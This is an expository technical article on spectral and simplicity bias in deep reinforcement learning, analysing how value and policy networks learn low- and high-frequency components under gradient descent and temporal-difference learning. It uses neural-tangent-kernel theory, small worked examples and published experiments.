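# Spectral and simplicity bias in the value and policy networks of deep reinforcement learning

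## Value networks, policy networks and what counts as a simple function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns using neural networks. One network may estimate future reward, and another may choose actions. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Networks trained this way tend to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. More broadly, they favour functions that are simple by some measure, which is called simplicity bias. Both biases matter to an agent because its reward estimates and its rule for acting are functions that a network has to fit.

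### A corridor with five states

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an example small enough to work by hand. Five states form a vertical corridor. The agent starts in one of the three inner states, labelled $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ from the top, and at each step takes one of two actions, up or down. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end of the corridor. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom and no reward otherwise.

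A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The best policy here is plainly to go down from everywhere. To compare policies in general, one adds up the rewards that follow, shrinking each by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V(s)$ is the expected value of this sum when starting from state $s$ and following a given policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of the sum after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best policy, going down has a value of 1 from $s_3$, 0.9 from $s_2$ and 0.81 from $s_1$. Going up from $s_2$ adds two steps, which reduces the value to about 0.73. Only the final step would have any value if $\gamma$ were 0, while up and down from $s_2$ would have the same value if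 $\gamma$ were 1, so the Q-function couldn't be used to choose between them.

These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, which for the best policy reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this kind of equation into a training rule. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent adjusts its estimate:

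$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the bracket is the TD error. Q-learning updates the Q-function in the same way, using the best next action in the target. Suppose all estimates start at zero and $\eta = 1$. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps from $s_3$ into the bottom end, so only the estimate for going down from $s_3$ changes, to 1. In the second episode a step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ raises the estimate at $s_2$ to 0.9, and in the third the estimate at $s_1$ rises to 0.81. Value spreads backwards through the corridor because each estimate is updated from its neighbour's estimate, which is called bootstrapping.

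A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a corridor, but a video game needs a value network instead. The update then changes the network's weights in proportion to the TD error. A step that raises the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others (the neural tangent kernel measures by how much), and it changes the target too, since the same weights produce it. TD learning converges under standard conditions with a table but can diverge with a nonlinear network.

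Many agents also have a policy network. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes a policy network, or actor, that selects actions and a value network, or critic, that estimates their value and passes its TD error back to the actor. A positive error means the outcome was better than the critic had estimated, so training makes the action more likely. Other agents have no actor. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from pixels, takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

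The two networks can have quite different functions to represent. In the corridor, the policy network only has to represent a constant, "down", while the value network has to produce different numbers for different states. An agent without an actor needs those numbers to be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. At $s_2$ the values of the two actions differ by 0.17, so the agent would choose the wrong action if the network underestimated the better one by 0.09 and overestimated the other by 0.09.

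### Slow and fast components

The frequency of a function is how rapidly its output changes as its input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use the example $y = \sin(x) + \sin(2x)$ in *Frequency Principle*. As $x$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, $\sin(x)$ completes one cycle and $\sin(2x)$ completes two. A network trained on this sum first learns something close to $\sin(x)$ and only later adds $\sin(2x)$. Fourier analysis breaks more complicated functions into sums of this kind, which lets researchers track how much of each component a network has learned.

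Frequency here is a property of the network's map from input to output, which is different from the frequency of an image. A photograph with sharp edges contains high frequencies, but those belong to the input. If a slight change to one pixel flips the network's output, the map has high frequencies even if the image is smooth.

Two groups reported the effect within weeks of each other in mid-2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the order can't be explained by the network reducing the largest errors first. When they randomly perturbed a trained network's weights, the high-frequency components degraded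 most, which suggests that high frequencies need finely tuned weights. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), from Xu's group, reported the same order on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). Xu and colleagues then extended the result to VGG16, a much larger image network.

Their 2019 paper compares a neural network with the Jacobi method, a classical iterative way of solving equations. On the same problem, the network converges fastest on the low frequencies and the Jacobi method on the high ones, so not every gradual fitting procedure learns low frequencies first. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks also learn low frequencies first under quasi-Newton training, so the effect does not depend on plain gradient descent.

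*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026) describes spectral bias as well documented and builds a method in theoretical physics on it. The stronger idea, that learning low frequencies before high ones is the main reason deep learning works, is still a hypothesis. The early experiments also all used fixed targets, whereas a value network's targets change during TD learning.

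### Five measures of simplicity

Studies of simplicity in reinforcement learning do not all measure the same thing, and at least five measures are in use.

**Frequency in the observation.** Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, summarize a network's frequency content as a single number. They evaluate the network on a regular grid of inputs, take the Fourier transform of the outputs, and average the frequencies, weighting each by its coefficient. A low average means the function varies slowly.

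A value function is **smooth along transitions** if it changes little between a state and the expected next state. The Bellman equation encourages this because, where there is no reward, it sets the value of a state to $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the two differ by one percent. But the value can still change sharply as a function of the observation. Suppose the corridor had a hundred positions and the agent saw only a room number, with the numbers in random order. The value would still change by one percent per step, but it would jump erratically from one room number to the next. Similarly, when an agent walks through a door, nearly every pixel can change while the value hardly changes.

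**Number of linear pieces.** Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces, each corresponding to one pattern of active and inactive units. Rahaman and colleagues give an upper bound on the high-frequency content of a ReLU network that grows with the number of pieces and the steepest slope, so a function with few pieces and gentle slopes cannot oscillate much. A large number of pieces does not imply high-frequency content, however, because many pieces can trace a gentle curve.

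**Description length** is the number of bits in the shortest code that reproduces the function. This minimum, the Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable, so researchers run a compression algorithm over a list of the function's outputs instead. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network in training as if it minimized the bits needed for the rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors on the data. The bits for the rule are fixed, while the bits for its errors grow with the number of examples. A crude rule, such as classifying any bird with water behind it as a water bird, therefore needs the fewest bits in total when there are few examples, but a longer and more accurate rule needs fewer when there are many. The same bias can thus favour different functions depending on the amount of data. In their tests on coloured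 digits, networks switched between features much as this account predicts.

**Effective rank.** This one describes a network's internal representation rather than its output. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect the activity of the last hidden layer for a batch of states and actions into a matrix $\Phi$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$ that give the strength of each independent direction. The effective rank is

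$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \geq 1-\delta\right\},$$

with $\delta = 0.01$. A low number means that the network describes many different situations with few features.

Teney and colleagues found that two of these measures, frequency and compressibility, were closely correlated across networks with random weights. The parity function is an exception. It takes a row of switches and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on. One line of code computes it for a row of any length, so its description is very short, but flipping any single switch always changes the answer. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that this sensitivity makes full parity the highest-frequency function on strings of bits. Networks generalize badly on parity, although a preference for short descriptions alone would have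 made it easy. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor generalization to parity's high frequency.

Measures of simplicity can also disagree on trained networks, so a claim that an agent has a simplicity bias means little unless it specifies the measure. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made the activation functions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, progressively smoother. An existing measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed close to 0.31. Their own measure, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image detail to its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. This ratio concerns image frequencies, so it is not the quantity that Rahaman and colleagues tracked either.

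### Simple functions before any training

Part of the bias is present before training starts. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs, and so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions it might compute. If random weights picked evenly among these, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequent ones all had low complexity by a compression measure. The pattern fits a bound from information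 theory,

$$P(f) \leq 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its approximate description length, and $a$ and $b$ are constants of the map.

This applies to individual functions. There are exponentially more complex functions than simple ones, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that the two effects roughly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. That is still a strong bias toward simplicity, because choosing uniformly among functions would almost always give a complex one. They then weakened the bias by switching to tanh activations with large initial weights, and trained networks with the strong and the weak bias on half of the 128 inputs. Both fitted those inputs perfectly, but on the other half the network with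 the weaker bias made far more mistakes when the target was simple, so training had not removed the difference.

The strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on the network's architecture. Teney and colleagues found that virtually every ReLU network with randomly sampled weights computed a low-frequency function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. In networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with larger weights or more layers. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity, removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, lowered complexity. Width had no effect. A ReLU network can still represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to find. An agent's designer can therefore strengthen or weaken the bias by choosing different components.

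### Realizing a reward function

Training on a reward function realizes it if the resulting policy scores near the best possible under that function. Training can fail to do this in three ways.

The network may be unable to represent the answer, either because it has too few units or because the observation lacks the necessary information. If two places in a maze look identical but require different actions, no function of the current view gets both right. In principle, size seldom limits what large networks can represent. Even the small network of Valle Pérez and colleagues could express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions.

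A network may also fail because training does not reach the right weights in the updates available, even though they exist. Spectral bias bears most directly on this kind of failure, because a value function with important high-frequency parts takes longer to fit. More updates do not always help. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks directly on the correct Q-values in a small grid world, the effective rank of the features stayed high. With bootstrapped targets, the rank collapsed and the features became steadily worse at fitting the correct values. On Atari games, networks with 512 features eventually used only 20 to 100 directions in feature space. More gradient steps on the same data made the collapse worse, while training on observed returns, without bootstrapping, avoided it.

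Finally, the agent may never reach the rewarded states. An agent that starts at the top of the corridor's three inner states and moves at random reaches the reward in one episode out of four, but with 99 inner states it would do so in only one out of a hundred. If the estimates start at zero, every target is zero until the agent first reaches the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. All three failures produce a low score, so a low score alone is not evidence of spectral bias.

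An agent that steps out of the top of the corridor can no longer reach any later outcome, while one that stays near the middle can still reach either end. Does the bias towards simple functions push trained agents towards policies that keep more outcomes reachable, or towards policies that give them up?

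## Mathematical analysis of which parts of a value function are learned first

Which parts of a value function a network learns first depends on bootstrapping and on how much an update at one state changes the estimates for other states. The effect on other states depends mainly on the architecture and usually favours slowly varying functions. Bootstrapping can instead favour rapidly varying ones. Both effects have exact formulas in simplified settings.

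### From gradient descent to a kernel

Suppose a network $f(x;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$ has to match fixed targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is nearly linear in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

A gradient step on half the summed squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

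$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_j \left(f(x_j)-y_j\right)\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0).$$

Substituting this into the linear approximation gives the change in output at any input:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_j K(x,x_j)\left(f(x_j)-y_j\right), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Now let $e$ be the vector of errors on the training inputs and $\mathbf{K}$ the matrix of kernel values between them. For small steps, $de/dt = -\eta\mathbf{K}e$. The matrix is symmetric, so the error splits into perpendicular eigenvectors that evolve independently, and the error $c_i$ along the $i$-th one is

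$$c_i(t) = e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}\,c_i(0),$$

where $\kappa_i$ is its eigenvalue. (Most papers call this $\lambda_i$, but $\lambda$ has another job below.)

For example, if the kernel is 1 between each of two inputs and itself and 0.8 between the two, an error that both inputs share has eigenvalue 1.8 and an error with opposite signs at the two inputs has eigenvalue 0.2, so training corrects the average nine times as fast as the difference. With many inputs, errors that neighbours share disappear early, and errors that alternate between neighbours last longest. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced this analysis, includes a calculation for 512 handwritten digits. The largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a nearly constant function, and the next was 0.00108.

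### How fast the eigenvalues fall with frequency

For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated that the eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network fall as $1/k^2$ at frequency $k$, so the time needed to learn a wave should grow as $k^2$. They then trained networks until the error fell to 5 percent. The measured exponent was 1.94 for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a residual network with ten hidden layers. In another run, on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14, the network fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. The ratio of these times is far larger than the factor of 12 predicted by the $k^2$ law, but the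 times mark different degrees of fit, so the run shows only the order in which the waves are learned.

The eigenvalues fall faster when the input has more dimensions. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) considers inputs with $p$ coordinates, scaled to lie on a sphere. For a two-layer ReLU network, the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$, where $k$ is the degree of a spherical harmonic, the equivalent of a wave on a sphere. On the circle $p=2$, which agrees with Basri and colleagues. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) gives the exponent as $-d-1$, which is equivalent if $d$ is the dimension of the sphere's surface, $p-1$. For ReLU networks, the number of updates needed grows as a power of the frequency, although the 2022 paper describes the growth as exponential. Doubling the frequency multiplies the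 learning time of these networks by 4 on a circle and by about 1,000 when $p=10$. The exponential gap that Ghosh and colleagues describe applies to infinitely smooth activation functions.

In a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), the eigenvalues for odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero, so the network can't learn those waves. Adding biases makes these eigenvalues nonzero without making the decline with frequency any steeper, according to *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020). Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that extra layers leave the rate of decline unchanged. Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, also found a polynomial decline for convolutional networks, the kind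 that agents use on pixels. By contrast, training only the last layer gives a rate of $k^{-p-2}$, according to Bietti and Mairal, which is a stronger bias towards low frequencies.

The order of learning also depends on the data. An agent visits some states much more often than others, and *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) gives a bound of about $k^2/p^*$ on the time to learn frequency $k$ for inputs on a circle, where $p^*$ is the lowest data density. If the least-visited region gets a tenth as many visits, the bound is ten times as long. The preference for low frequencies also comes partly from the data. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), a network learned waves near a chosen frequency before slower ones when its inputs were constructed so that their correlations oscillated at that frequency.

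### Where the kernel account breaks down

The derivation treats the kernel as fixed, which is exactly true only for an infinitely wide network. *Neural Tangent Kernel* reports a test on four-layer networks in which, after 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at a width of 500 units but had hardly changed at 10,000. Bietti and Mairal thought it unclear whether the best networks train in this "lazy" way, with weights that barely move, though they cite evidence that it may describe early training and the outermost layers.

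According to the theorem about depth, depth makes almost no difference in the kernel account, yet some functions are provably much easier to approximate with deep networks than with shallow ones. Bietti and Bach see this as a limitation of the kernel account, which leaves out a network's ability to learn new features. Basri and colleagues found that the $k^2$ law held up well in deep networks, but they tested it on small regression problems with fixed targets.

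### Temporal-difference learning in a table

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a table of values, where an update at one state has no direct effect on any other. The policy is fixed, and a matrix $P$ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under it. If the agent trains on observed returns, each estimate moves straight towards its correct value:

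$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V^\pi - V.$$

Every part of the error then shrinks at rate 1. Under TD learning the target contains the agent's own estimates:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma PV - V.$$

The correct values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma PV^\pi$. Subtracting shows that the error $E = V - V^\pi$ obeys $dE/dt = -(I-\gamma P)E$. Along an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the error therefore shrinks as

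$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t}.$$

An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near 1 is smooth along transitions, meaning that it hardly changes, on average, from one state to the next. An eigenvalue of $-1$ means that the eigenvector's expected value changes sign at every step. TD learning removes the roughest errors first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error decays at a rate of 0.01 and an alternating one at a rate of 1.99.

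With a discount factor of 0.99, if every estimate is too low by 1, every target is too low by 0.99, so each state has a TD error of only 0.01 to learn from. If the errors instead alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ from one state to the next, a state whose estimate is too high has a target that is too low, and the TD error has a magnitude of 1.99. The training loss squares the TD error, so the alternating errors contribute about 40,000 times as much to the loss as the constant error.

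Lyle and colleagues confirmed this order on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They divided the positions and velocities into a grid and tracked the errors along 25 of the smoothest eigenvectors and 25 rough ones with negative eigenvalues. The errors along the rough eigenvectors disappeared sooner, although the value function consists mostly of smooth components.

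The result requires a transition matrix with a full set of real eigenvectors, so it does not cover some very simple cases. In the five-state corridor under the policy "always down", every eigenvalue is zero and the eigenvectors do not span the space of value functions. State values there are learned in order of distance from the reward, nearest first. *StructRL* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that learn the whole distribution of returns, with learning most active first in states near the goal and later in more distant ones. If the agent instead walks around a closed loop in one direction, the eigenvalues are complex and their real parts set the rates of learning. The rough parts of the value function are again learned before the smooth ones.

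### A ring of twenty states

With a value network, the kernel and the transition matrix act together. The kernel form of TD learning in Lyle and colleagues' paper is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \mathbf{K}\,(R + \gamma PV - V).$$

The eigenvectors of this combined system generally have no simple relation to those of $\mathbf{K}$ or $P$. An exception is a ring of 20 states where the agent moves left or right with equal probability and the kernel depends only on the distance between two states. Waves around the ring are then eigenvectors of both $\mathbf{K}$ and $P$, and with a learning rate of 1, the error along the $i$-th wave shrinks at rate $\kappa_i(1-\gamma\lambda_i)$.

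A wave with $k$ cycles has $\lambda_k = \cos(2\pi k/20)$. For the kernel, take $\kappa = 1$ for the constant component and $1/k^2$ for the others, following the law for ReLU networks on a circle. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the rates are:

| Cycles around the ring | $\lambda$ | Network trained on returns, $\kappa$ | TD in a table, $1-\gamma\lambda$ | TD with a network, $\kappa(1-\gamma\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
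| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 10 (alternating) | −1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

A network trained on returns learns the constant component 100 times as fast as the alternating one. Under TD learning, it learns the alternating component twice as fast as the constant one, so bootstrapping reverses the kernel's order for these two. Among waves of one cycle or more, the slower ones are still learned first, but the ratio of the fastest learning speed to the slowest falls from 100 to about 3. This happens because, for slow waves, $1-\lambda$ grows roughly as $k^2$ while $\kappa$ falls as $1/k^2$, and the two nearly cancel.

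The reversal also requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.98. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the constant component has rate 0.1 and the alternating one 0.019, so the constant component is learned first, as the kernel alone would predict. Adding input dimensions also works against the reversal. For small random steps on a sphere, $1-\lambda$ still grows roughly as $k^2$, but the ReLU eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$. With more than two coordinates, low frequencies should therefore still be learned first among the non-constant components.

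The constant component is learned slowly, and it can be a large part of the value function. If one of the twenty states gives a reward of 1, the constant part is 5, while the one-cycle wave has an amplitude of 1.7 and the alternating wave only 0.025. But an error that is the same for all states and actions doesn't change which action looks best, so an agent could act well long before its value estimates are accurate.

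So far, neighbouring states have also looked alike. Suppose instead that each move takes the agent nine places left or right around the circle as it appears in the observation. The matrices still share eigenvectors, but a wave that changes slowly along transitions now has nine cycles in the observation. Its rate is $0.058/81$, or about 0.0007, while the wave with one cycle in the observation has a rate of 1.94. The Bellman equation tends to make value functions smooth along transitions, but here the network learns these smooth components most slowly, because the kernel and bootstrapping both slow their learning.

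On the ring every rate is positive, so TD learning converges, but Lyle and colleagues give an example in which it does not. Their agent moves in one direction around 50 states, with a reward at state 25. It never updates the last ten states but still uses their estimated values in its targets. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a kernel that spreads updates widely, the estimates diverged, while training on returns with the same kernel remained stable. When trained on returns, the wide kernel predicted the values of the ten untrained states better, but it smoothed over the jump in value at the reward. A very narrow kernel fitted the jump but predicted zero for the untrained states.

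Yang and colleagues quote a condition that guarantees convergence. With uniform data and $\gamma = 0.99$, an update's effects on all other states must total at most about 0.5 percent of its effect on its own state. The condition is not necessary, since learning on the ring converges even though the ring's kernel easily violates it. Yang and colleagues use the condition to argue for Fourier features, which change the kernel so that updates spread less and high frequencies have larger eigenvalues.

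### Tests in deep agents

In a real network the kernel changes during training, and Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning changes it so that the network generalises less between states. Early targets are rough because information about distant rewards has not yet spread, and a network must treat neighbouring states separately to fit them. An expansion of the training dynamics for finite steps also contains a further term that discourages updates at one state from affecting others. The agent should therefore come to resemble a lookup table. In a small test, networks trained first on high-frequency targets and then on a value function interpolated badly between the training states, so an early phase of rough targets can have a lasting effect.

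To measure this in full-sized agents, they introduced the **update rank**. They sample transitions from an agent's stored experience and take one optimizer step on each separately. Each step gives one row of a matrix, which records how much the network's output changes at every sampled state. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that are larger than a tenth of the largest. The matrix has full rank for a lookup table, where each step changes only the value of its own state, and rank one for a network with a single weight, where all the rows are multiples of one another.

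The DQN agents started with a low update rank on Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, the rank had risen well above that of an untrained network after 5 million frames, and the update matrices looked much like those of a tabular value function. Agents trained without any reward kept a low rank, as the theory predicts for targets with no rough components. C51, which learns a distribution over returns, behaved similarly. The comparison between dense and absent rewards is only suggestive, because rewards also change which states an agent visits and how large its updates are.

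Lyle and colleagues compared the effects of TD learning and policy gradients, which train the actor, using two agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They trained the agents on 10 levels of each game. PPO uses one shared network for actor and critic, while DAAC keeps them separate. DAAC's critic, which receives only TD gradients, had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training. The actors had the lowest rank early on, but some later overtook the critic. In games such as bigfish, heist and miner, keeping the critic's gradients out of the actor's network clearly lowered the actor's early rank.

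A network could show both this rise in update rank and the collapse in effective rank that Kumar and colleagues attribute to bootstrapping, because the two ranks measure different things. Effective rank concerns only the last hidden layer's features, whereas update rank describes how a training step, through all the layers and the optimizer, changes the outputs. The timing may differ too, since repeated updates on the same data worsen the collapse, while the rise in update rank appears early. Neither result alone justifies saying that TD learning makes value networks simpler or more complex.

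If the damage comes from early targets, distillation should avoid it, because it trains a fresh network only on the finished agent's outputs. Lyle and colleagues trained DQN agents on four Atari games for 50 million frames, then trained fresh networks to copy them, with as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million frames of play. Copies trained to predict the agent's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of the four games, and they changed their action less often than the agent did when the researchers added noise to the image. Copies trained on the agent's values were also more robust than the agent, but less so than those trained on its actions.

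Lyle and colleagues copied the PPO policies on ProcGen and tested the copies on new levels. Their gap between training and test scores was consistently no larger than the originals', and test scores rose significantly in bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight. But unlike its teacher, a copy never trains on TD errors, and its targets never move. Lyle and colleagues credit both differences, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It is stronger evidence that the history of a network's targets matters than that the rough parts of a value function are learned before the smooth parts.

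Among the Atari copies, a network trained on advantages (each action's value minus the average over actions) ended up with a much lower update rank than networks trained on the values themselves, and it still played well. The part of the Q-function that determines the choice of action may therefore be simpler than the whole function.

### Noise, frozen targets and learned features

The formulas above describe average updates. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise from sampling a limited number of episodes. For a linear value estimate with fixed features and a fixed policy, it finds that the error plateaus at a level proportional to $\eta\gamma^2/B$, where $B$ is the number of episodes in each batch. The plateau arises because TD targets contain the fluctuations of the weights being learned, and ordinary regression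 does not have one if the features can represent the target. Value estimation on Mountain Car showed the predicted dependence on $\eta$ and $B$, and gradually lowering the learning rate removed the plateau.

Their theory also lets us rank reward functions by difficulty, by splitting the correct weights into the modes of TD learning and measuring how much lies in the fast ones. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a dense reward put more weight in fast modes than a sparse reward, and the value error fell faster. Reward shaping can help for the same reason if it moves the target towards features that vary a lot between states.

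Longer look-ahead also changes the order. If a target adds up $n$ rewards before using an estimate, $\gamma\lambda$ in the rate becomes $(\gamma\lambda)^n$. With $n=10$, the rate for the constant component in a table rises from 0.01 to 0.096, and as $n$ grows every rate approaches 1, the rate for observed returns. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) applies a related idea to representations of which states an agent will visit later. Treating several steps as one weakened the high-frequency components and improved performance in a four-room environment, whereas raising the discount factor alone did not.

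Another complication is that DQN computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy only occasionally. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, point out that Lyle and colleagues' equations update both sides at once. They derive a closed-form solution for very wide networks with frozen targets and changing batches of data, and prove that the kernel stays constant in this setting too. (*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) contains a similar argument for TD learning on a fixed dataset.)

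Freezing the targets affects the order of learning. Between refreshes the network does ordinary regression, so the kernel's bias toward low frequencies applies in full. If the network fits each frozen target completely, every refresh multiplies each error component by its $\gamma\lambda$. On the ring, the constant and alternating errors shrink by 1 percent per refresh, while the five-cycle wave, with $\lambda = 0$, disappears after one refresh. The alternating error is slow only because the agent always moves. If the agent stayed put half the time, that error would have $\lambda = 0$, and only the smooth components would be slow.

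Even in a fully solvable model, an agent may not learn simpler functions first. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), the value is a quadratic function of the state. TD learning learns the linear part along each feature at a rate proportional to that feature's variance, $\sigma^2$. It learns most of the quadratic parts at rates that grow roughly as the product of two variances, $\sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2/2$. When the variances are large enough, the agent learns quadratic parts before linear ones.

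Some theory now covers networks that learn features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU critics of finite width in specially constructed environments, where the correct targets are constants plus quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation. The first update with an informative target shifts the hidden layer towards the quadratic signal. Updating all the weights gives a response to that signal $2(d+1)$ times as large as updating only the last layer, or 22 times for ten dimensions. The critic for one step can learn from targets computed by a still-inaccurate critic for the next step, so learning at the later step need not finish before learning at the earlier step starts.

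The number of updates required grows roughly as the length of the episode times $d$. The guarantee excludes errors that are the same for all actions, since these don't affect which action is chosen. On a sphere, these quadratic signals are harmonics of degree 2, so the theorem covers only low frequencies. The agent in the proof also explores at random until training ends, and only then adopts the policy derived from its critics. In most deep reinforcement learning, the policy changes as the values do, which changes the transition matrix and its eigenvectors.

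## Small problems whose exact value function is known

On most benchmark tasks nobody knows the true value function, which makes it hard to tell why an agent scored badly. Some problems are small enough for researchers to calculate it exactly and compare it with the one a network learns.

### Doubling a number

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem in which the state is a single number $s$, at least 0 and less than 1. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. Action 1 does the same and then adds a small amount $\kappa$:

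$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = 2s + \kappa \bmod 1, \qquad \kappa = 2^{-H}.$$

Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter much. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever $s$ is in the upper half of the range, and a small penalty of $2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$ each time it takes action 1. For each action, the next state is a function of the current state with at most three linear pieces.

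The best policy is easiest to see with $s$ written in binary. The first digit is 1 exactly when $s$ is in the upper half, so it equals the current reward. Doubling drops the first digit and shifts the rest one place left, so under doubling alone the digits of the starting state are the successive rewards. Action 1 also adds 1 to digit $H$ of the new state, which was digit $H+1$ of the old one. If that digit was 0, it becomes 1, and the agent collects an extra reward $H$ steps later. If it was 1, it becomes 0 and carries to the left, which does more harm than good. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 when digit $H+1$ is 0, and action 0 otherwise. Since this digit changes every $2^{-(H+1)}$ as $s$ increases, the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces.

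With $H=4$, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.75, $\kappa$ is 0.0625, the fee is about 0.21 and the policy has 32 pieces. The states 0.6875 and 0.71875 lie in neighbouring pieces:

| State | In binary | Q-value of action 0 | Q-value of action 1 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | 0.10110 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 1 |
| 0.71875 | 0.10111 | 2.62 | 1.86 | 0 |

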